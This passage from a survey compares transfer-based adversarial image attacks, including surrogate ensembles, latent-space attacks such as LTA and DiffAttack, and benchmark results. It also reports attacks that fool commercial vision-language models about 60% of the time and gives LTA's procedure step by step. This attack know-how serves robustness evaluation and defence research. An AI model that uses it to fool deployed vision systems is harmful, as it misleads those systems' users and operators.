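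The paper first appeared in February 2026, but the revised version includes much newer victim models. The tests cover six commercial models and two open ones, Qwen3.5-9B and InternVL3.5-8B. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol were the hardest to fool, with success rates of 60% to 61%. With a budget of 4, every transfer attack in the comparison was weak against them.

These two models are therefore still vulnerable, though apparently less so than OpenAI's models of early 2025, which a simpler version of the attack fooled over 90% of the time. The evidence for an improvement is limited. The main results come from 100 pairs of pictures, so a rate of 60% has a margin of error of about 10 points either way. Another language model scores whether each answer conveys the target's meaning. Developers also update commercial models without notice, so the same test may give different results later.

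### An ImageNet surrogate against the same kind of victim

An attacker can disrupt a vision-language model without using a web-trained encoder. In *Perspective-Invariant Attack with Enhanced Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, Liang, Cao and Xiao (2026) used only an ImageNet ResNet-50 as the surrogate. Their attack, PIA, is an iterative attack that computes gradients on altered copies of the picture. It makes each copy by moving the picture's four corners at random, which simulates a photograph of the picture taken from another angle. PIA-Mix replaces about half of these copies with ones from SID, an attack that resizes the picture and blends parts of it.

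Liang and colleagues altered 100 ImageNet pictures and asked three commercial models a closed and an open question about them. The closed question gave the true label and asked whether the picture showed it. The open question asked for the main object, and Claude-3.5 judged whether the answer matched the label.

| Attack | Question | Qwen2-VL | Claude-3.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BSR | closed | 80% | 49% | 38% |
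| BSR | open | 69% | 66% | 51% |
| PIA-Mix with DIM and TIM | closed | 91% | 61% | 57% |
| PIA-Mix with DIM and TIM | open | 81% | 82% | 75% |

These percentages aren't corrected for mistakes on clean pictures. A model may describe an unaltered photograph correctly without giving ImageNet's narrow label, and with the open question that counts as a success for the attack. The differences between attacks are therefore better evidence than the rates themselves. The victim models are also old by 2026 standards.

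On GPT-4o, M-Attack's *targeted* success rate of over 90% is higher than any of these untargeted rates, although targeted attacks on ImageNet classifiers are nearly always harder than untargeted ones. The two papers use different pictures, prompts and judges, and an answer that conveys the target's meaning may still mention the original subject. Even so, the reversal suggests that the choice of surrogate matters a great deal. CLIP's encoders learned to represent whatever a caption might mention, which is closer to what a vision-language model needs than an ImageNet classifier's ability to separate a thousand labels.

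The same resemblance makes it hard to say what data the attacker has. Developers of open vision-language models often build them around a published image encoder, sometimes CLIP's. An attacker who uses CLIP against such a model may have weights the victim was built from, as Huan and colleagues did when they used the public model from which their victims were fine-tuned. For commercial models, outsiders know neither the encoder nor the training data, so they can't tell from the success rates whether transfer comes from shared weights, shared images or similar training.

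### How much each extra surrogate adds

Many pretrained networks are now free to download, so an attacker can use dozens of surrogates where Liu and colleagues used four. *Scaling Laws for Black box Adversarial Attacks* (2024) measured how the success rate changes with the number of surrogates. It tested each attack on seven image classifiers chosen to differ from the surrogates in architecture and training settings, including Swin, ConvNeXt and ResNeXt models.

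Success rose with the number of surrogates on all the victims, and when the target was fixed, the rate of increase depended on the victim. The paper also reports that the loss measured on the victim falls exponentially as surrogates are added, much faster than earlier theoretical bounds guaranteed. If, for example, each new surrogate removed a tenth of the remaining loss, ten would leave about 35% of the original loss and twenty about 12%, so the second ten would help much less than the first.

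With few surrogates, the results varied widely with the choice of models, so a regular trend over many surrogates is a poor guide to how any particular set of three or four will perform. This may help explain why the basic targeted ensemble did poorly against transformers in the 2026 test.

The trend also can't continue indefinitely if the surrogates share errors, because averaging doesn't correct those. Adding more ImageNet classifiers cancels out the peculiarities of each architecture, but not the features that every model learns from ImageNet and that a victim trained on other data may lack. Adding encoders trained on other datasets could address this. To test it, researchers would have to compare ensembles of equal size, one with models all trained on the same dataset and the other with models trained on different ones.

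### Searching inside an image generator

The attacks described so far use pretrained networks to calculate the loss, but others use one to construct the altered picture. Image generators such as Stable Diffusion contain an autoencoder and a diffusion model. The encoder compresses a picture into a much smaller latent code, the diffusion model removes noise from the code step by step, and the decoder expands the code back into a picture.

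DiffAttack starts from the latent code of the picture to be attacked. The attacker usually runs the denoising process backwards for a few steps, changes the code, runs the process forwards again and decodes the result. The attacker repeats this until the picture fools the surrogate and the diffusion model no longer recognises its content. Another loss term preserves the layout by keeping the diffusion model's attention maps close to those of the clean picture.

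DiffAttack averages 48.2% in the 2026 test, compared with 38.3% for MI-FGSM. It does worse than MI-FGSM on VGG-16 (51.3% against 57.9%) but much better on ViT (30.7% against 14.5%) and DiffPure (34.3% against 13.3%). Wang and colleagues attribute its modest scores to its emphasis on making the change hard to see.

In March 2026, Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Transfer Attack*, simplified the search by leaving out the diffusion process and keeping only Stable Diffusion's autoencoder. For a picture of 256 by 256 pixels, their attack, LTA, adjusts a latent code of 4,096 numbers instead of 196,608 pixel values. It works as follows:

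1. Encode the picture x as a latent code z.
2. Decode z into a picture x′.
3. Make four randomly resized and cropped copies of x′ and average the surrogate's loss on them.
4. Adjust z to raise this loss, with a penalty where x′ exceeds the pixel budget.
5. Every ten rounds, blur the accumulated change to z slightly.
6. Return to step 2, for 150 rounds in all.

The decoder has learned to produce natural pictures, so small changes to the code tend to produce smooth changes over larger areas instead of fine noise. Fine noise is often specific to one surrogate, and defences that clean the picture remove it easily. TIM's blurred gradients have a similar effect. Shaar and colleagues report that LTA beats the strongest earlier attack by up to 34.3 points against defences that clean the picture.

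The next table shows success rates averaged over eight undefended ImageNet victim models, excluding the surrogate. Like BFA, P2FA and ILPD change the image's pixels according to the surrogate's internal features.

| Surrogate | DiffAttack | Best pixel-based attack tested | LTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 45.9% | 82.2% (BFA) | 88.7% |
| ResNet-152 | 56.1% | 89.4% (P2FA) | 91.5% |
| VGG-16 | 61.8% | 76.7% (ILPD) | 98.3% |

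LTA enforces its perturbation budget less strictly than the other attacks, which makes its lead uncertain. It only adds a penalty of 10 times the excess averaged over all pixel values, which are scaled from 0 to 1, and it outputs the decoded picture without clipping. If every pixel value moved by 32/255 instead of the permitted 16/255, the penalty would be about 0.63. The surrogate's cross-entropy loss can rise by several times that much, so exceeding the budget could improve the search's overall objective. The autoencoder also reproduces pictures imperfectly, so some pixels may exceed the budget before the attack begins.

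LTA fools ViT on 93.7% of pictures with VGG-16 as the surrogate, surprisingly more than the 71.3% with ResNet-50. Shaar and colleagues suggest that VGG-16 relies on simpler and more general features, but BFA's rate against ViT falls from 49.5% with ResNet-50 to 30.4% with VGG-16. A larger perturbation might explain LTA's result. Clipping LTA's pictures to the budget and testing them again would show how much of the lead remains.

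### The line between the two kinds

DiffAttack and LTA both use a generator but don't train one, so DiffAttack fits poorly in the generation-based class where Wang and colleagues put it. The simplest latent attack optimises a latent code z for each picture to maximise L(f(Dec(z)), y), where Dec is a decoder with fixed weights.

A latent attack is optimisation-based if attacks are classified by what the attacker solves for, because it runs a new search for each picture. The decoder only changes which pictures the search can reach. Techniques for iterative attacks also work on latent attacks. In *A Unified Framework for Stealthy Adversarial Generation*, Pei, Ma and colleagues (2025) apply momentum, random transformations and ensembles of surrogates to a diffusion model's latent code.

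The amount of computation supports the same classification. LTA computes 150 × 4 = 600 surrogate gradients per picture, as well as passes through the decoder. After about 2,100 pictures, it has used as many surrogate gradients as BIA or DSVA needs for one training pass over ImageNet, without training a generator. DiffAttack's 48.2% is therefore not evidence of how well a trained generator transfers.

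Published weights also make the distinction between optimisation-based and generation-based attacks less clear. An attacker who downloads AnyAttack's decoder neither trains a generator nor searches for a perturbation, because someone else already did the optimisation when training the decoder.

| Attack | What the attacker solves for | How often | Pretrained networks used | Images to collect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
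| PDCL-Attack | generator's weights | once | VGG-16 and CLIP | ImageNet, with labels |
| DSVA | generator's weights | once | DINO and MAE | ImageNet, without labels |
| AnyAttack, trained by the attacker | decoder's weights | once | CLIP's image encoder and others | a large unlabelled collection and a smaller task dataset |
| AnyAttack, downloaded | nothing | never | encoder and trained decoder | one target picture |
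| M-Attack | pixels | for each picture | several image encoders | one target picture |
| DiffAttack | latent code | for each picture | diffusion model and ImageNet classifier | none |
| LTA | latent code | for each picture | Stable Diffusion's autoencoder and ImageNet classifier | none |

The division between optimisation and generation still indicates when the attacker does the computing, but not which attacks depend on a large dataset. M-Attack, DiffAttack and LTA require at most one extra picture, but they use networks trained on millions of pictures or more. PDCL-Attack and DSVA require ImageNet itself, although their surrogates are just as easy to download.

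## 2023 to 2026: What common benchmarks show

Most results so far come from papers that introduce an attack, and the researchers usually also choose the surrogate, the victims and the rival attacks. Four groups have tested many existing attacks under common conditions. Li, Guo and colleagues built a benchmark called TA-Bench in *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (2023). Li and Guo also worked on the earlier no-box attack that trains auto-encoders on 20 pictures. Also in 2023, Yu, Gu and colleagues tested attacks across four types of network in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Transferability*, and Suya and colleagues timed attacks as part of their review. The 2026 test by Wang and colleagues is the largest of the four.

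| Benchmark | Attacks | Victims | Budget | How long each attack runs | Trained generators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TA-Bench | more than 30 | 25 | 8, with some tests at 16 | 100 rounds | yes |
| Yu and colleagues | 12 | 18 | 16 | 40 rounds | no |
| Suya and colleagues | 11 | several | 16 and 8 | equal running time | no |
| Wang and colleagues | more than 100 | 13 | 16 | 10 rounds (untargeted) | yes |

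### Gains that disappear against a stronger baseline

Many newer attacks do worse than older ones in the 2026 test. VMI-FGSM, the variance-tuning attack from 2021, averages 52.7%, and ten of the 21 gradient-based attacks that Wang and colleagues list after it score lower. DEM, which transforms the picture, averages gradients over several randomly resized copies and reaches 68.1%. Seven of the 15 transformation attacks listed after it score lower. Wang and colleagues blame unfair comparisons, in which inventors often left out strong competing attacks. Some inventors compared their transformation attacks with gradient-based attacks, which usually score lower.

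VMI-FGSM isn't an entirely fair baseline either, since it computes many gradients per round and some of the attacks that score below it compute only one. AI-FGTM, for example, replaces the signed step with a smoother one and computes a single gradient per round. But its score of 36.3% is also below the 38.3% average of MI-FGSM, which computes the same number of gradients.

Li and colleagues did equalise the number of gradients. Variance tuning backpropagates 20 times per round, so they compared it with a plain attack that averages the gradients of 20 noisy copies of the image. The plain attack transferred better. Two other attacks, IR and TAIG, also lost to plain baselines that used the same kinds of altered copies and the same number of gradients. Li and colleagues conclude that these attacks probably work because they average gradients over altered copies, rather than for the reasons their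 inventors gave. This agrees with the suspicion that averaging, more than flatness, explains the success of attacks that seek flat maxima.

Li and colleagues also searched for the best combination of existing techniques. The winning attack adds random noise to the picture, drops random patches of the perturbation, resizes and shifts the result, and uses a form of momentum. It computes one gradient per round, or 100 per picture. They tested the attacks on pictures that all the victims had classified correctly. Averaged over ten surrogates, the victims' accuracy fell to 91.6% after I-FGSM, 87.6% after MI-FGSM and 42.4% after the combined attack.

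Several attacks that had looked strong compared with I-FGSM did not improve this combination. The table shows the effect for surrogates retrained before the attack. All surrogates are ResNet-50s, the budget is 8, and a lower figure means a stronger attack.

| Surrogate | Victims' accuracy after I-FGSM | Victims' accuracy after the combined attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.8% | 35.7% |
| Adversarially trained | 47.5% | 43.0% |
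| DRA | 48.6% | 51.1% |
| LGV | 74.8% | 31.8% |
| MBA | 63.4% | 27.1% |

DRA and adversarial training help I-FGSM most, but both make the combined attack worse. MBA and LGV help both attacks. With a budget of 16, though, DRA's surrogate does about as well as an ordinary one in the combined attack (victim accuracy is 14.7%, compared with 15.3%). DRA still helps against three adversarially trained victims, lowering accuracy from 94.2% to 88.3%. These results make DRA's high untargeted scores less impressive, since a better search on an ordinary surrogate can achieve much of the same gain. Li and colleagues chose their combination by testing it on ordinary surrogates, which may put retrained ones at a disadvantage.

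A fair comparison also requires giving each attack the same information. Among query-based attacks, ODS-RGF, which uses four surrogates to guide its queries, had been compared with Square Attack, which uses none. Suya and colleagues gave Square Attack the same four surrogates and used them in the simplest way, trying a transfer attack first and querying the victim only about the images on which it failed. Square Attack's average number of queries fell from 2,317 to 117, compared with 1,242 for ODS-RGF.

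### Rankings that change with the victim

Yu and colleagues suspected that researchers had overestimated transfer by testing mainly on convolutional networks, which share similar designs. Their 18 victim models are four convolutional networks, seven transformers, four spiking networks and three dynamic networks. A spiking network passes signals as discrete pulses, and a dynamic network processes more of the image only if its confidence is low after a first pass.

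The best attack depended on the victim model. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, LinBP did better than SGM on VGG-16 (91.5% against 85.4%) but worse on a small vision transformer (15.2% against 21.6%). IR did better than MI-FGSM on convolutional networks and transformers, but worse on spiking and dynamic networks. The ranking also changed with the perturbation budget.

One of Yu and colleagues' results contradicts the 2026 test by Wang and colleagues. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, Yu and colleagues found that VMI-FGSM did worse than MI-FGSM on all but one of the 17 other victims. On VGG-16, MI-FGSM scored 62.0% and VMI-FGSM 56.9%, whereas Wang and colleagues report 57.9% and 70.8%. The two tests nearly agree on MI-FGSM, so the disagreement probably comes from how each group implemented variance tuning or chose its settings. Yu and colleagues used 40 rounds instead of 10, and a slightly larger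 step. A common benchmark removes differences between papers, but its implementation can still favour some attacks.

Yu and colleagues also propose three stricter ways to score an attack. One averages the outputs of all 18 models, including the surrogate, and treats the result as a single victim. Another counts how many of the 18 models each picture fools, and the strictest counts only pictures that fool all of them. With a vision transformer as the surrogate, DIM fooled the averaged model on 36.6% of pictures and 9.4 individual models on average, but only 5.6% of pictures fooled every model, which was the best result on the strictest measure. The paper's abstract claims that no adversarial example transfers to all the models, but its own figures contradict this. The strictest measure suits an attacker who must fool many unknown systems with one picture. For an attacker who faces one system,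 the average success rate is a better measure of their chances.

Both 2023 benchmarks found that transformers made good surrogates. In TA-Bench, Li and colleagues combined SGM with their improved search. The combined attack left the four transformer victims with accuracies of 37% to 48% when the surrogate was a ResNet-50, and the five convolutional victims with only 28% to 37% when the surrogate was a transformer. Tests that use the standard ResNet-50 surrogate therefore probably understate how effective iterative attacks can be.

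### The number of rounds

Giving every attack the same number of rounds puts faster attacks at a disadvantage, so Suya and colleagues instead gave each attack 30 minutes per batch of images. After 100 rounds of a targeted attack on DenseNet-201, SMI-FGSM was slightly ahead of MIDI-FGSM, which combines momentum with random resizing. But MIDI-FGSM runs nearly twice as fast, and it did better when both had equal time. With a long enough run, its success rate rose from below 20% to nearly 80%, still in less time than 40 rounds of Admix took.

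An attacker can't easily tell when to stop. The attacks fooled their own surrogates on almost every picture within a few rounds, long before transfer peaked. The surrogate's loss isn't a reliable guide either. Against an adversarially trained Inception-v3, success peaked at around ten rounds, but the loss kept rising until the end. A fixed limit of ten rounds, as in the 2026 test, is therefore too low for some attacks and about right for others.

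Suya and colleagues also recommend harder tests, because many attacks have success rates close to 100% in easy ones. With a perturbation budget of 8 instead of 16, some untargeted attacks fell below 60%. Against an adversarially trained victim, the success rates of the best and worst attacks differed by about 30 percentage points.

### Generators against iterative attacks

TA-Bench directly compares trained generators with an iterative attack on the same surrogate, ResNet-152. The budget is 8, and the figures are the victim models' accuracy after the attack.

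| Attack | ResNet-50, VGG-19 and Inception-v3 | Four transformers | All ten victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relativistic attack | 41.3% | 86.1% | 70.0% |
| LTP | 9.3% | 81.2% | 52.9% |
| BIA | 26.3% | 91.0% | 68.2% |
| TTP | 45.1% | 94.3% | 77.9% |
| C-GSP | 55.6% | 91.4% | 80.2% |
| Combined iterative attack | 6.8% | 45.8% | 31.1% |

The iterative attack beats the best generator, LTP, by almost 22 points. The two are close on the three older convolutional networks, with LTP slightly ahead on VGG-19. Most of the gap comes from newer networks, especially transformers. The iterative attack also needs less computation here. It uses about 500,000 gradients for the 5,000 test images, while a single training pass over ImageNet uses 1.28 million.

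Some of the conditions favoured the iterative attack. Li and colleagues chose its components by testing combinations on the same ten victims, but ran the generators according to their official implementations. TTP and C-GSP aim at a chosen class, so a test that only measures lost accuracy doesn't suit them. Researchers also developed these generators mainly for budgets of 10 or 16, and Zhao and colleagues found that TTP lost more than an iterative attack when they cut the budget from 16 to 8.

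Li and colleagues point out that a generator that produces its output in one pass cannot directly use the combined attack's techniques. An attacker could still apply noise, resizing and shifting while training the generator. TTP already trains on altered copies, and Wang and colleagues recommend training generators with such transformations.

The 2026 test gives a much closer result. The table lists its strongest generator, LTP, and three optimisation-based attacks: OPS, with the highest average; DRA, with the highest average of those that retrain the surrogate; and MEF, the strongest gradient-based attack. The last column gives the number of surrogate gradients for the 1,000 test pictures, based on estimates from earlier sections.

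| Attack | All 13 victims | Without ResNet-50 | Four transformers | Five defences | Surrogate | Images to collect | Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPS | 91.2% | 90.4% | 94.8% | 82.0% | ResNet-50 | none | 260,000 to 9 million |
| DRA | 86.4% | 85.8% | 82.0% | 82.3% | retrained ResNet-50 | ImageNet, with labels | at least 25.6 million |
| MEF | 77.5% | 75.7% | 81.6% | 60.3% | ResNet-50 | none | about 200,000 |
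| LTP (generator) | 75.1% | 73.0% | 78.9% | 52.7% | probably ResNet-50 | unlabelled pictures | 1.28 million per pass over ImageNet |

LTP's surrogate is uncertain because the caption for the generator results doesn't name one. The benchmark's general rule is that attacks use ResNet-50 unless the paper specifies otherwise, but that can't be true of every attack in the group, since DSVA uses DINO and MAE. ADA and GE-AdvGAN also do worse on ResNet-50 than on the other three convolutional networks, which would be surprising if ResNet-50 were their surrogate. LTP's own scores can't be used to identify its surrogate, because it fools all four convolutional networks on at least 98% of pictures. The uncertainty barely affects LTP's average, which is 73.0% or 73.1% whichever of the four is left out.

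MEF's lead of 2.4 points over LTP depends on the choice of victims. LTP does better on the three other convolutional networks (99.0% against 93.6%), on Visformer and Swin, and against the defence HGD. MEF does better on the other two transformers and the other four defences. Without ViT and DiffPure, LTP would lead by 81.5% to 81.4%.

The scores also don't reflect LTP's need for a training set, or how little computation it needs per picture once trained. Even a clear win for MEF or LTP would apply only to those two attacks. OPS scores 16 points higher than LTP, though it may use several times as much computation.

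The gap between generators and iterative attacks is larger in TA-Bench than in the 2026 test. TA-Bench tests generators at a perturbation budget of 8 and the 2026 test at 16, but the two also use different surrogates, victims and iterative attacks. Any of these differences could explain the larger gap, so the benchmarks don't show how the gap changes with the budget.

### What the benchmarks leave out

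Most surrogates and victims in these benchmarks are trained on the same data, ImageNet. Li and colleagues chose this setting because nearly all recent work assumes that the attacker either has the victim's training data or can find a model trained on it. They withhold other information from the attacker, such as how the victim resizes and crops its input. When they restored these steps, the victims' average accuracy under I-FGSM rose from 86.2% to 87.8%. Wang and colleagues chose their images because earlier papers widely used them. Both choices make new results comparable with old ones, but they also repeat the old assumption about data. The DUMB test varied the source of the training images but included no trained generators.

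Suya and colleagues are more critical of this assumption. They argue that a real attacker can probably collect many pictures somewhat like the victim's, but not a sample from the same source. They say they know of no attack designed for an attacker with plenty of such data and no access to the victim. However, their classification counts only the surrogate's training data, so it leaves out a generator's main additional requirement, its own training data. For example, it places the relativistic attack among those that need no collected data, even though its generator needs a large set of paintings or comics.

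None of the four benchmarks includes generator training in the resources an attack needs. Suya and colleagues timed only iterative attacks, because time limits are easy to apply to them. Wang and colleagues ask researchers to report how much computation an attack uses, since many recent attacks owe their success to computing more gradients, but their own results list only success rates. They recommend comparing attacks within each of their six classes and testing how well attacks from different classes combine, rather than comparing the classes with each other. This is reasonable for ranking similar methods, but it doesn't help an attacker or defender who wants to know which kind of attack is more effective.

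The budget of 16 is also a convention, which Wang and colleagues follow. Li and colleagues use 8 to keep the perturbations almost imperceptible. With a ResNet-50 surrogate, their combined attack leaves victim models with 15.3% accuracy at a budget of 16 and 35.7% at 8.

Smaller details can also change the scores. Wang and colleagues note that newer published weights for ResNet models are more robust than the old ones, so two tests on "ResNet-50" may use different victim models. They also recommend saving adversarial examples as ordinary image files before testing. Many researchers pass unrounded pixel values straight to the victim model, but a real attacker usually has to submit a file.

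### A fair test

A fair comparison would give both kinds of attack the same surrogates, images and computing time, and vary how closely the attacker's data matches the victim's.

Generator training has to count towards the cost, so the result depends on how many pictures the attacker wants to alter. Suppose training takes T surrogate gradients and the attacker has n pictures. An iterative attack costs the same if it uses T/n gradients per picture. With T equal to 1.28 million, one pass over ImageNet, the allowance is:

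- 1,280 gradients per picture for 1,000 pictures, enough for OPS with ten samples of each kind;
- 128 for 10,000 pictures, enough for the combined attack from TA-Bench;
- about one for a million pictures, enough only for FGSM.

The test should therefore report success for several values of n. It should also measure running time on one machine, as Suya and colleagues recommend, because counting surrogate gradients leaves out the generator's computation.

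Equal data means that both attackers get the same images and can use them as they like. An iterative attacker could use labelled images to retrain the surrogate with LGV or MBA, and the other attacker could train a generator on them. Suya and colleagues recommend testing attacks with both small and large amounts of data, which would show when a generator becomes worthwhile. Both attackers should also tune their settings on the same set of victim models, separate from those in the final test, so that neither benefits from knowing the final victims.

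The surrogate's training data and the pictures that the attacker collects should vary separately:

| Setting | Surrogate's training data | Attacker's pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Everything matches | the victim's training images | the victim's training images |
| Same source | separate images from the same source | separate images from the same source |
| Only the surrogate matches | the victim's training images | another kind of image |
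| Only the pictures match | another kind of image | unlabelled images from the victim's source |
| Nothing matches | another kind of image | another kind of image |

Nakka and Salzmann's four settings already cover much of this range for generators. The fourth row is the most unusual. Even Naseer and colleagues' test with an X-ray surrogate didn't include a generator trained on ImageNet photographs. The images in that row need to be unlabelled, because an attacker with enough labelled ones could train a better surrogate.

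The researchers would have to train the victim models from random weights so that none of them inherits ImageNet features. They should run each attack at perturbation budgets of 8 and 16, training each generator several times per budget from different random starts. Random noise and a fixed pattern such as HIT's tiled circles should serve as baselines.

Comparing the first and third rows would show how much a generator's attack weakens when its training images don't match the victim's. Comparing the first and fourth would show how much each kind of attack weakens when only the surrogate is mismatched. If generators and iterative attacks both weaken far more in the second comparison, the surrogate's training data matters more than the images the attacker collects. If generators weaken about as much in the first comparison as in the second, their need for suitable images is a real disadvantage,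 and iterative attacks would be the better choice for an attacker who has a good surrogate but can't collect such images.
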